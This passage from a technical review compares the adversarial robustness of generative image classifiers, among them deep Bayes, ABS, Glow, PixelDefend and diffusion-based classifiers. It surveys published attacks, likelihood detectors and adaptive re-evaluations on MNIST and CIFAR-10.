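GBZ infers codes from the image, and a separate network then predicts the class from the codes. On the photographs, GBZ had the lowest clean accuracy of all the models, at 89.35%, compared with 97.00% for the Bayesian network. The attack results exclude GBZ's errors on clean images, because Li and colleagues attacked only the 1,577 of the 2,000 images that every model had classified correctly.

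### Detection in deep Bayes

Li and colleagues combined these classifiers with three detection rules. Marginal detection applies a threshold to log p(x), and logit detection applies one per class to log p(x, y). Divergence detection averages the class probabilities over the training images of each class and rejects an image if its own probabilities differ too much from the average for its predicted class, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because this rule needs only class probabilities, it also works for discriminative classifiers. On MNIST, it flagged more than 95% of the successful adversarial images from an attack that looks for the smallest change and so ends up close to the decision boundary.

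Because images from outside the training distribution can get very high likelihoods, Li and colleagues suggested also rejecting images whose log p(x, y) exceeds an upper limit, but they left this for later work.

The likelihood rules detected large perturbations well on digits. On images of airplanes and frogs, they missed perturbations of size 0.1, even though these were clearly visible and often fooled the classifier. Li and colleagues suspected that squared pixel error was the wrong measure for natural images.

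They also tried an attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector, and concluded that it could not defeat both. This was partly true for digits at a limit of 0.2. As they put more weight on evading logit detection, the attack fooled GBZ less often. At the attacker's best setting, GBZ classified 71.2% of the digits correctly and the detector flagged 22.4% of the successful attacks, so about 22% of all digits were misclassified without being flagged.

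The conclusion does not hold for the photographs. GBY classified only about 30% of the attacked photographs correctly, and the detector flagged about 1%. Li and colleagues conjectured that the attack had found a "hole" of model density close to the region the model assigns to real images. Fetaya and colleagues' counterexample has the same kind of flaw, a nearby region where a wrong class has high density.

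### Features instead of pixels

Li and colleagues tested their fully generative models on only two CIFAR-10 classes because GFZ and GFY were less than 50% accurate on the full ten-class task. For that task, they trained the deep Bayes models on the internal features of VGG16, a discriminative network with 93.59% accuracy, and these versions reached about 90%. Under attack, they kept more of their accuracy than VGG16 did, particularly with features from a middle layer, and logit detection worked much better than it had on pixels.

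The generative part of such a classifier models the distribution of features, not of images. It cannot detect a perturbation that gives an image of a frog the features of an airplane, because its only input is the features. The classifier's robustness therefore depends on how hard it is to change the output of the ordinary discriminative network that produces the features, and small perturbations can change that output a great deal.

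### The adaptive re-evaluation

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and circumvented all of them, including deep Bayes in the GBZ version that Li and colleagues had found most robust. One sign that the original attacks were too weak was that they failed to reduce MNIST accuracy to zero even when they could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn every digit into the same grey square, so a strong attack should leave almost no correct answers.

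The score for each class in GBZ has four parts: the error in reconstructing the image, the error in predicting the label from the code, and the log-probabilities of the code under the prior and under the encoder. Tramèr and colleagues found that only the label part mattered, because the other three hardly differed between classes. An attack that focused on the label part reduced accuracy below 5% on both MNIST (with a perturbation limit of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (with a limit of 8/255).

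This is the clearest experimental support so far for the argument about the small label term. The part of the score that measures how well the model fits the image was supposed to make the classifier robust, but it barely influenced the decision. But the finding is specific to GBZ. In GFZ, GFY and ABS, the decoder depends on the class, so reconstruction errors could differ more between classes.

The divergence detector also failed, catching only 20% of the successful attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though Tramèr and colleagues had not yet designed their attacks to evade it. When they did, they fooled the classifier and detector together on 99% of CIFAR-10 images. An attack on the VGG16 features then succeeded on every image, which confirms that the features were the weak point.

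On MNIST, the combined attack succeeded about 90% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the failures to the random sampling of the ten codes, which also made the classifier mislabel unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. When they held the random numbers fixed, the attack succeeded on every digit and the model's accuracy did not change.

Li and colleagues checked whether their classifiers only appeared robust because the gradients were unhelpful to an attacker. Attacks that did not use gradients did less damage than attacks that did, and Li and colleagues took this as evidence of real robustness. The later results show that this comparison is not enough, since both kinds of attack can be weak.

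### Latent dimension and the ABS figures

Tramèr and colleagues did not test their attacks on ABS and left that as an open exercise. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, developed an attack on defences that search for a code at test time, including ABS. Their attack estimates how the best code shifts when the image changes, which earlier attacks had ignored or approximated crudely.

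They report that their attack breaks ABS more effectively than earlier attacks, including the one Schott and colleagues designed for it. This suggests that the published robustness figure for ABS was too high, but it does not provide a corrected one. Chen and colleagues used their own networks and mainly tested two-class problems, such as telling 3s from 5s, with codes of 32 numbers instead of eight. Neither re-evaluation therefore confirms the original results on all ten digits, which remain estimates based on the attacks available in 2018.

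Chen and colleagues also examined whether shorter codes make these defences more robust. Their example was DefenseGAN, which replaces the input with the closest picture a generator can produce and passes it to an ordinary classifier. The table gives the average L2 change needed to fool DefenseGAN on MNIST. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the distances are twice as large as on Schott and colleagues' scale.

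| Length of the code | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 5.76 |
| 16 | 9.24 | 5.64 |
| 32 | 7.13 | 5.57 |

Shortening the code from 32 numbers to eight makes the defence 63% more robust when measured with the earlier attack, but the difference is only 3% with the new attack. The earlier attack assumes that the altered image stays close to something the generator can produce, and this assumption becomes less accurate as the code gets shorter. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from a weakness in the earlier attack.

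There are theoretical reasons to expect short latent codes to give some robustness. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives an upper limit on the robustness of every classifier when a smooth generator produces the images, and concludes that such a generator with very long codes would be incompatible with robust human vision. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) fitted mixtures of Gaussians to MNIST zeros and sixes and attacked the ideal classifier for those mixtures. In its examples, the classifier first failed at a perturbation with an L2 size of 22.6 with one latent dimension, 11 with ten and 7 with 100. But these results concern the images' true distribution, or a classifier that knows it, and giving a trained model a short code does not change that distribution.

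Chen and colleagues also found holes in the space of codes, where the generator produces pictures unlike any real data, or even pictures of classes absent from its training data. Such holes are hard to detect. In ABS, a hole could allow the decoder for a wrong digit to produce a picture close to the input, which would reduce d in the robustness bound and therefore the safe distance.

### What the digits made possible

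Part of the robustness on MNIST comes from almost all the pixels being black or white. If a classifier rounds each pixel at mid-grey, an L-infinity change of 0.3 leaves most of the rounded image intact. Rounding raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary network from 0% to 64% without a generative model. Binary ABS scored 13 points higher than that.

The L2 results rely on pixel distance being a good guide to the class. MNIST digits are centred, similar in size and drawn on an empty background, so images of the same digit overlap a lot. A nearest-neighbour classifier that only compares pixels gets 96.9% right, and its median adversarial perturbation has an L2 size of 1.5, slightly larger than that of the adversarially trained network. ABS does better still, because it compares an image with everything its decoders can generate instead of a fixed set of examples. But it also relies on pixel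 distance, since its guarantee is large only if other classes' images are far away by that measure.

Digits are also simple enough for eight numbers to capture most of the variation within a class, so a search through thousands of these eight-number codes can find a good match. Clothes in the same format are already harder. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (Alirezaei and Tasdizen, 2022) classifies an image by searching for the closest picture that a generator can produce for each class. It correctly classified 97.50% of clean digits but only 84.48% of clean Fashion-MNIST images. Under a one-step attack with a limit of 0.3, computed on a substitute network, accuracy was about 96% on digits and between 72% and 78% on clothes. This is a weak test because the attacker does not use the classifier's own gradients.

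Two photographs of the same animal can differ in almost every pixel, and the squared distance between them mostly reflects background, position and lighting. In a preliminary experiment, ABS classified only 54% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so its robust accuracy there could not exceed 54%, however slowly its scores changed with the input.

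## The same classifier on digits, photographs and digits with photographic backgrounds

The robustness that ABS and deep Bayes showed on digits could come from the methods or from the digits. Fetaya and colleagues trained conditional Glow classifiers of nearly the same design on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked both classifiers. One attack changed the prediction on every CIFAR-10 photograph without being detected, but never succeeded on MNIST digits. To find out why, the researchers put digits on photographic backgrounds.

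### A likelihood threshold under two attacks

Fetaya and colleagues tested the reweighted Glow and the version with the split prior, each with a likelihood threshold detector. The threshold was 1.4 bits per dimension for digits, which accepts every test image, and 4.0 for photographs, which accepts only 78.6% of real test images. The photograph threshold was unusually strict, since most detectors in this field reject 1% to 5% of clean images.

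The attacker could change a digit by an L2 distance of up to 1.5, the limit Schott and colleagues used. For photographs the limit was 33/255, or 0.13, about a quarter of the usual 0.5. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size would shift each color value by 0.6 on the 0–255 scale.

The first attack, by Carlini and Wagner, follows gradients. It looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

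‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ(x′) measures how far a wrong class is from winning and c sets the weight of that term. To target the detector as well, Fetaya and colleagues followed Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, and added a second penalty:

ℓ_det(x′) = max(0, −log p(x′) − T)

Here T is the detection threshold, so the penalty disappears once the detector accepts the image.

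The second attack, the boundary attack, needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the model assigns to a wrong class and moves it toward the image under attack, keeping the wrong label at every step. To include the detector, Fetaya and colleagues treated rejected images as an extra class, "non-image". The attack normally starts from random pixels, which the detector always rejects, so they started from a real image of another class.

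In the table, the first number is the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The number in brackets is the share that fooled the classifier, detected or not.

| Images and attack | Classifier targeted: reweighted | Classifier targeted: split prior | Both targeted: reweighted | Both targeted: split prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0% (100%) | 1% (100%) | 17% (100%) | 14% (100%) |
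| MNIST, boundary | 43% (82%) | 36% (80%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0% (97%) | 0% (0%) | 6% (99%) | 3% (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, boundary | 67% (100%) | 72% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled both digit models on every image, so any protection on digits came from the detector. At the same perturbation limit, ABS had kept a robust accuracy of 80% against the attacks of its time.

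On photographs, the detector stopped at least 94% of gradient-based attempts, even when the attacker knew about it, but the boundary attack got past it every time. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues, who had reported similar robustness to the Carlini–Wagner attack, did not try the boundary attack.

The gradient-based attack may have failed because its two penalties differ so much in scale. A difference of a few nats can decide the class, while log p(x) can change by thousands. Carlini and Wagner warn that no value of c works well when the loss varies over several orders of magnitude. Their first attack on a different detector failed for this reason. The detector caught 60% of the adversarial images until they rewrote the loss.

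The entry of 0% (0%) for the split prior on CIFAR-10 is almost certainly an error or a failed run. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled this classifier on every image when it also had to evade the detector, so it is very unlikely to have failed on every image at the easier task of fooling the classifier alone.

The zeros for MNIST overstate how robust the digit models are. The simpler boundary attack had already found undetected errors near the digits for 43% and 36% of the images, and an attacker could use those. The modified attack fails because it can move only through images that the detector accepts, whereas the simpler attack can cross rejected regions and sometimes ends in an accepted one. The digit models are still clearly more robust than the photograph models, which failed at a limit less than a tenth as large.

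### Blending two images

Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the boundary attack succeeds when the region between two classes looks normal to the detector. To check this, they took pairs of images x₀ and x₁ from different classes and blended them:

x_α = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₀

As α goes from 0 to 1, the first image fades out and the second fades in. The experiment used only images that the model classified correctly and the detector accepted, with 100 blends scored on each path.

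For digits, the likelihood fell as the blend moved away from the real images, and the model became less confident in both classes. Only 0.5% of 1,487 paths stayed above the likelihood threshold throughout. For photographs, all 1,179 paths stayed above it. The blends had slightly higher likelihoods on average than the real photographs at either end, and the prediction changed smoothly from one class to the other.

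An equal blend of a frog image and a truck image shows neither, so a good model of photographs would give it a low likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues conclude that the model they tested "mashes" the classes together. This fits Ardizzone and colleagues' finding that class centres collapse under likelihood training.

But the blends may also score well because they contain less detail. When two unrelated, equally detailed photographs are blended equally, the standard deviation of the differences between neighbouring pixels falls to √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, of its original value. Smaller differences usually take fewer bits to encode, which means a higher likelihood. Blending two photographs of frogs would reduce detail in the same way, so the high likelihood does not by itself show that the model confuses the classes.

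Blending affects digits differently. Their pixels are nearly all black or white, so an equal blend of two digits is grey wherever they differ. The model could reject these blends because of the unusual grey areas, without recognising that each image contains parts of two digits.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to variation unrelated to the class. Once we know an image shows a 3, the average of all 3s predicts most of its pixels well. If we know only that a photograph shows a cat, we still don't know where the cat is, how it is posed or what is behind it.

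The number of bits needed to describe an image splits into two parts:

H(x) = I(x; y) + H(x|y)

The mutual information I(x; y) is what the image and its class have in common, and H(x|y) is the variation left once the class is known. I(x; y) is at most 3.32 bits in both datasets, but H(x|y) differs greatly between them. The code length of an MNIST digit is about 1,000 bits, so the class accounts for very little of it. Fetaya and colleagues call the class a "large source of uncertainty" in the pixels of MNIST, which may be true of the pixels' variance.

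To increase this part alone, they created a dataset called BG-MNIST by replacing the black background of each digit with a random greyscale CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit and its label stayed the same. In other versions, they first blurred the photographs to remove some of the fine detail. They trained a reweighted Glow on each version.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
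| BG-MNIST, strong blur (width 5) | 99% | 1.67 |
| BG-MNIST, slight blur (width 1) | 99% | 3.30 |
| BG-MNIST, no blur | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

Adding photographic backgrounds to the digits hardly affected accuracy, but unblurred backgrounds quadrupled the number of bits, which cut the label's share of them to about a quarter of what it had been. By this measure, the images became even harder to model than colour photographs, perhaps because the three colour channels of a photograph largely repeat one another.

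Without blur, the likelihood of blends of two images did not drop between the classes, as with CIFAR-10, even though the model still recognised 98% of the digits. Adding variation unrelated to the class was therefore enough to produce the failure, so neither low accuracy nor the difficulty of recognising animals and vehicles can be the whole reason for it on photographs.

Kim and Yoon also found that likelihood follows entropy more than content. Their method adds more noise to less familiar images. It still ranked familiar images above foreign ones when the flow received only the noise, without the image, so the content could affect the likelihood only through the amount of noise.

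Besides adding variation, the backgrounds removed the black areas that make altered digits easy to spot. Carlini and Wagner had found that a detector based on principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies most, relied on the same clue. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of real digits are almost always zero, while an attack usually makes them slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, it found no difference between real and adversarial images. The BG-MNIST results don't show how much of the change in the blending test comes from losing this clue rather than from the added variation.

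Fetaya and colleagues do not report any attacks on BG-MNIST, so the evidence linking backgrounds to adversarial robustness is indirect. The blends show that the likelihood does not separate the classes, but a blend differs from both originals far more than an adversarial image is allowed to differ from its original. The experiment does not test whether a model would learn the digits from plain likelihood training, because every model in the table was trained with extra weight on the label.

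In BG-MNIST, the background is independent of the digit, whereas in real photographs it often helps to identify the class, as when a ship appears on water. A classifier can rely on such clues, and the experiment does not cover attacks that exploit them.

### PixelDefend

Two years earlier, a likelihood detector for photographs had seemed to work. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) started from a form of the off-manifold conjecture, that adversarial images have low probability under the training distribution. They trained an autoregressive model, PixelCNN, on clean images and used it to protect an ordinary discriminative classifier.

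Their detector compares the likelihood of an input with those of the N training images. If T of them are no more likely than the input, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

If an input is at least as likely as only 499 of the 50,000 training images, its p-value is about 0.01. Perturbations of up to eight brightness steps lowered the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images enough for the test to detect most of the perturbed images. The attackers knew the classifier's weights, but their attacks did not target the PixelCNN.

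One result in the same paper suggests that the test was responding to added fine detail rather than to the attack itself. Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, though it reduced the classifier's accuracy much less.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, repeated the detection experiment with a threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension. It rejected 1% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 99.7% of adversarial ones. They then changed the attack to minimise

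J(x′) − λ log p(x′)

where J(x′) is the lead of the true class over the best wrong class, and λ is the weight on likelihood. The detector now caught none of the adversarial images. Many of these images scored better than the photographs they came from, so lowering the threshold would not have helped.

A gradient-based attack was enough here, unlike in the experiments of Fetaya and colleagues, but the conditions were easier. Changing every value by eight brightness steps gives an L2 size of 1.74, over 13 times their limit of 33/255. The threshold also accepted 99% of real photographs, compared with 78.6% in their experiments. The two results therefore do not show that PixelCNN is easier to evade than Glow.

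PixelDefend can also repair images instead of rejecting them. It replaces each pixel value in order with the most probable value within a set distance of the original, given the values already chosen. An ordinary classifier then labels the repaired image. Song and colleagues reported that the method raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 84% on Fashion-MNIST.

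PixelDefend's developers considered it impractical to attack the repair step and the classifier together, because gradients fade as they pass back through so many replacements. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the gradients from the outputs for slightly altered images. In their tests, PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy against an attack computed on the unprotected classifier, but only 10% against one aimed at the repair step and classifier together. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced PixelDefend's claimed accuracy with an ordinary network from 46% to 9%, at nearly the same limit on the size of the attack's changes to the image. It also found that PixelDefend did not make an adversarially trained network any more robust.

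### Density detectors on features

Before PixelDefend, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers who were unaware of the detector, knew its type and training method, or knew all its parameters. Attackers with full knowledge evaded all ten. Only two detectors made attacks much harder, and only on simple datasets.

One of the ten estimates the density of features instead of pixels. It compares an input's activations in the classifier's last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class, and rejects the input if there are few close matches. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. In 80% of cases, the closest adversarial image had a higher density than the original photograph. Modelling features had helped detect images from other datasets, but an attack on the classifier changes those features directly.

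On MNIST, the detector caught attacks aimed only at the classifier. An attack that also raised the density evaded it, but the average L2 change needed rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice. Carlini and Wagner compare this detector to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which already works fairly well on digits. They caution against testing defences on MNIST alone.

### Attacks on the likelihood itself

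An attacker can also change the likelihood without trying to change the class. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) notes that a single gradient step can make a foreign image extremely likely, or make a real one unlikely without visibly changing it. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) measured the effect on Glow. The table gives the average bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 after an attack that changes each pixel value by at most the stated number of brightness steps to lower the likelihood. In hybrid training, half of each batch consists of attacked images.

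| Training | No attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Attacked images only | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

With ordinary training, changing each pixel value by at most one step made the average image about 8,900 bits less likely. The extreme value at eight steps is specific to this model, since a Glow trained on bedroom photographs reached only 27 bits per dimension under the same limit. RealNVP was also sensitive. On CelebA portraits, an attack of this size raised its score from 2.9 to 24.9, while random noise raised it only to 5.8.

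For a Gaussian model, Pope and colleagues derive the most damaging direction exactly. At the mean, it is the direction in which the data vary least, like direction B in the earlier two-class example. The likelihood is steep along such directions, and a perturbation chosen to change the class will often also move the image along them, making it much less likely. This may help explain why Fetaya and colleagues' detector caught most Carlini–Wagner attacks.

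This sensitivity lets an attacker trigger false alarms, because a photograph's likelihood can fall far below any reasonable threshold while the photograph looks unchanged. Pope and colleagues also raised the likelihood of noise. They changed an image of random pixels by up to eight steps, and Glow scored the result at 4.2 bits per dimension, close to its score for real photographs, although the image still looked like noise.

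Hybrid training made the likelihood far more stable, with little decline in performance on clean images. An eight-step attack still lowered the average image's log-likelihood by about 7,000 bits. Pope and colleagues did not attack a class decision, so their results do not show whether a more stable likelihood would protect a generative classifier.

### Recent adaptive evaluations

Attackers still defeat detectors that hold up well in ordinary tests, although the 2026 evaluations below concern scores computed from a classifier and not image likelihoods. *TriScore* (2026) proposes a detector for foreign inputs and also attacks it, varying the weight λ on evading detection. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean inputs, the attack fooled the classifier and passed the detector on the following shares of inputs:

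| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% |

Testing only at λ = 2 would have made the detector look fairly strong on all four networks. Fetaya and colleagues' gradient-based attack on photographs could have had weak results for a similar reason. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends reporting an attack's success rate along with the detection rate, so that readers don't mistake a weak attack for a good detector.

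*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied the reverse problem, in which large, visible changes make an image unrecognisable to people but the classifier keeps its original label. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance between features, which amounts to fitting Gaussians to them, flagged all of these images. An attack that also targeted the detector evaded it and fooled the classifier just as often as before. This is only a loose parallel, because the changes were large and meant to preserve the prediction.

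Some researchers now test groups of inputs instead of single images. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare a batch's features with those of clean images, measuring how widely the features spread and how they react to noise. They report almost certain detection with batches of ten at a limit of 4/255, and robustness to an adaptive attack designed for their test. Such a test can detect that a batch contains adversarial images, but it does not identify which ones.

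## Conflicting robustness results for score-based and diffusion classifiers

In 2021, a classifier that compares class-conditional likelihoods under a diffusion model misclassified every CIFAR-10 image its developers attacked. In 2024, another group reported a diffusion-based classifier with 75.67% robust accuracy under the same L-infinity limit on the perturbation. Both classifiers apply Bayes' rule to a network trained to remove noise from images. They differ in how they compute the likelihood, whether they alter the image first, and which attacks they were tested against.

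### Exact likelihoods and zero robust accuracy

In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues trained one diffusion model that takes the class label as an extra input. A separate model for each class, as in ABS, would have seen only a tenth of the images, which made training unstable and caused overfitting. To score an image, their classifier solves the model's differential equation once per class, moving the image along a deterministic path until it becomes noise:

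log p(x|y) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ ∇·f(x_t, t, y) dt

Here x_T is the end of the path, p_T is the Gaussian density of the noise, and f is the velocity along the path. The divergence ∇·f measures how fast the space around the path expands. Computing it exactly would take too long, so they estimated it with random vectors and averaged over 30 draws.

The classifier reached 95.04% accuracy, nearly matching an ordinary network's 95.42%, and modelled images better than the flow classifiers had, at 3.11 bits per dimension. Both results made it a fairer test of the idea.

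Zimmermann and colleagues attacked the score-based classifier with projected gradient descent. They computed gradients through the differential equation and checked them against numerical estimates. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes, so they attacked only 216 images. Robust accuracy was 0% both at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and at an L2 limit of 0.5. The small sample hardly matters, because if the true robust accuracy were above 1.4%, there would have been a more than 95% chance that at least one image withstood the attack.

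They also repeated the blending test that Fetaya and colleagues' models had failed, using 500 pairs of photographs and 24 points on the path between each pair. On average, the classifier gave blends a lower likelihood than the photographs at either end. It was still vulnerable to attack, so high likelihoods for blends cannot be the whole explanation for the lack of robustness.

It may still explain part of the earlier result. Fetaya and colleagues used blends to show how an attack could pass a likelihood threshold detector, but Zimmermann and colleagues used no detector, and their attack only had to change the label.

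The better model still assigned higher likelihoods to smooth images. When Zimmermann and colleagues blurred or compressed the test images or added fog, accuracy fell but likelihood rose.

They suggest two reasons why the success on digits did not carry over to photographs. Squared pixel distance, which ABS relies on, matches human perception poorly for photographs, and their model has no short latent code. The second reason has little support. Better attacks on DefenseGAN removed most of the apparent benefit of short codes, and the more robust diffusion classifiers described next have no short code either.

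### Classifying by denoising error

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, used the evidence lower bound instead of the exact likelihood. Their score for class y is

−(1/T) Σ_t w_t E‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²

This is the negative of the average denoising error over T noise levels. x_t is the image with noise ε added at level t, ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise, and w_t is the level's weight. One noise sample per level was enough because averaging over all the levels already made the score stable.

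The full method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, first changes the image to increase its likelihood. It takes five gradient steps to reduce the denoising error, computed without a class label, and keeps every pixel value within eight brightness levels of the input. This is meant to return an attacked image to a region where the model's estimates are accurate. A modified network saves time by predicting the noise for all ten classes at once.

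They attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, a standard suite of gradient-based and black-box attacks that adjusts its own step sizes. The table shows their results, except for the exact-likelihood figures, which come from Zimmermann and colleagues. DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The adversarially trained networks learned partly from images generated by a diffusion model.

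| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood | 95.04% | 0% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% |
| Denoising error | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Input optimisation, then ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| DiffPure | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% |
| Adversarial training for L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
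| Adversarial training for L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |

The earlier paper lists an adversarially trained network by Rebuffi and colleagues at 82.32% for L-infinity and 66.56% for L2, but these two values are almost certainly swapped. Chen and colleagues tested two networks trained with the method of Rebuffi and colleagues. The one trained for L-infinity reached 63.28% against L-infinity attacks, and the one trained for L2 reached 81.05% against L2 attacks. The earlier paper's two values may therefore also come from different networks.

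Chen and colleagues report 100% robust accuracy for an "optimal" diffusion classifier, and therefore attribute the remaining errors to inaccurate density estimates. That classifier is optimal for a set that contains the test images with their correct labels, so the result doesn't show how a model would handle new photographs. The classifier compares an input with the stored images of each class and favours the class with the closest ones. An attack within the L-infinity limit moves a photograph by at most 1.74 in L2 distance, while two CIFAR-10 photographs are typically more than ten times that far apart, so the attacked photograph remains closest to its own stored copy.

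### Optimising the input before classification

Even without input optimisation, the denoising-error classifier was much more robust than the exact-likelihood one, especially against L2 attacks. Optimisation therefore cannot explain the whole conflict, but it accounts for more than half of the headline L-infinity figure. When Chen and colleagues put the same optimisation in front of an ordinary network, they got 71.68%, only four points below the full method. Most of the robustness reported at that L-infinity limit therefore does not require a generative classifier.

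The optimisation relies heavily on choosing one noise level at random for each step. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all levels at every step instead, the ordinary network's robust accuracy fell from 71.68% to 2.34%. They argue that the random choice makes the classifier's output smoother and does not merely hide useful gradients from the attacker, because they averaged gradients over repeated runs to account for the randomness. Diffusion classifiers relied on this randomness less. For the version that evaluates each class separately, the same change lowered robust accuracy from 80.07% to 73.24%.

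### Attack strength and sample size

The 0% for the exact likelihood is more certain than the 75.67% for the Robust Diffusion Classifier, because a better attack could still lower the 75.67%.

The main attack on the Robust Diffusion Classifier approximates gradients by treating the optimisation step as if it left the image unchanged. The exact gradient requires second derivatives and too much memory for five optimisation steps, so Chen and colleagues tested it on a version with one step. Robust accuracy there was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with the approximation, a difference of two images. The approximation works well for one step, but the paper includes no test of the exact gradient on the five-step version behind the headline figure.

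DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from the published 71.29% to 44.53% when they attacked it with exact gradients and a larger step size. Earlier attackers had done much the same with PixelDefend.

Other attacks on the Robust Diffusion Classifier reduced its accuracy less than the main one did. One was designed to change the predicted class while keeping the denoising error low, so that the optimisation step would not alter the attacked image further. A similar attack had defeated PixelCNN's detector, but the classifier kept 77.54% accuracy. Another attack was aimed at matching the class scores of a target image from a different class. Accuracy was then 90.04%, slightly higher than on clean images, so the attack had failed to find useful changes.

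The same problem affects a test with StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values. StAdv reduced the accuracy of the network adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks to 2.93%, but the denoising-error classifier scored 93.55% with and without the attack. Since StAdv did not lower this classifier's accuracy, it may be badly suited to attacking it.

The evidence that the gradients are usable is stronger. Repeated gradients for the same image had a cosine similarity of about 98.5%, where 100% means the same direction, so noise did not hide the direction of attack. Averaging gradients over five or ten samples instead of one made no difference on 64 images. The attacks also completely broke a differently trained version of the same network, so they can defeat this architecture.

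Sampling error is too small to explain the conflict, but it does matter for rankings. With 512 images, a robust accuracy of 75.67% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The Robust Diffusion Classifier's 4.77-point lead over the best adversarially trained network amounts to about 24 images. On a reduced version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it led by 1.76 points, or fewer than five of 256 images.

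### Averaging over noise and learning to denoise

The exact-likelihood classifier follows one deterministic path per class, while the denoising classifier averages its prediction errors over many noisy versions of the image, so an adversarial pattern must still work after noise is added. Chen and colleagues found that using fewer noise levels greatly lowered robust accuracy but hardly affected clean accuracy. The robustness therefore depends on averaging over many noise levels, even though a few are usually enough to classify clean images.

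*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* reports a similar effect without an attacker. Its classifier uses a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which represents an image as grids of discrete codes and predicts them from coarse to fine. Adding a little noise to the image before encoding it changed 69% of the codes and noticeably changed the estimated likelihood, although the reconstructed image looked almost the same. Averaging the likelihood over ten noisy versions of each image raised accuracy from 83.30% to 88.26% on 100 ImageNet classes.

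But averaging scores over noise does not by itself make a classifier robust. Chen and colleagues trained one version of their multi-class network with the usual classification loss, which rewards a lower denoising error under the correct class than under the others. This version still averaged its scores over noise and classified 82.48% of test images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0%. It had also lost the ability to denoise, and the images it generated looked like noise. Chen and colleagues suspect that having to remove noise forces a network to learn robust features.

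Learning to denoise is not enough either, since Zimmermann and colleagues' network learned to denoise but misclassified every attacked image. Of these three designs, only the one that combined denoising training with averaging kept substantial robust accuracy. This fits the idea that both are necessary, but the networks, training weights and attacks also differed. Neither paper includes the direct test, which would be to attack both the exact likelihood and the denoising error of the same diffusion model.

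### A smoothness guarantee

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, prove that averaging over noise gives some protection against every attack. Let h be the picture that the network recovers from a noisy version of image x, assuming class y. The squared error is

‖h − x‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖x‖² − 2 h·x

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the comparison. The remaining terms depend on averages of h and ‖h‖² over Gaussian noise. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the noise is much larger than δ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the averages can change only a little, however sharply h varies. This argument requires the pixel values of h to stay between 0 and 1.

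For any quantity between 0 and 1, averaged over noise with standard deviation σ, the change is at most

2Φ(‖δ‖ / 2σ) − 1

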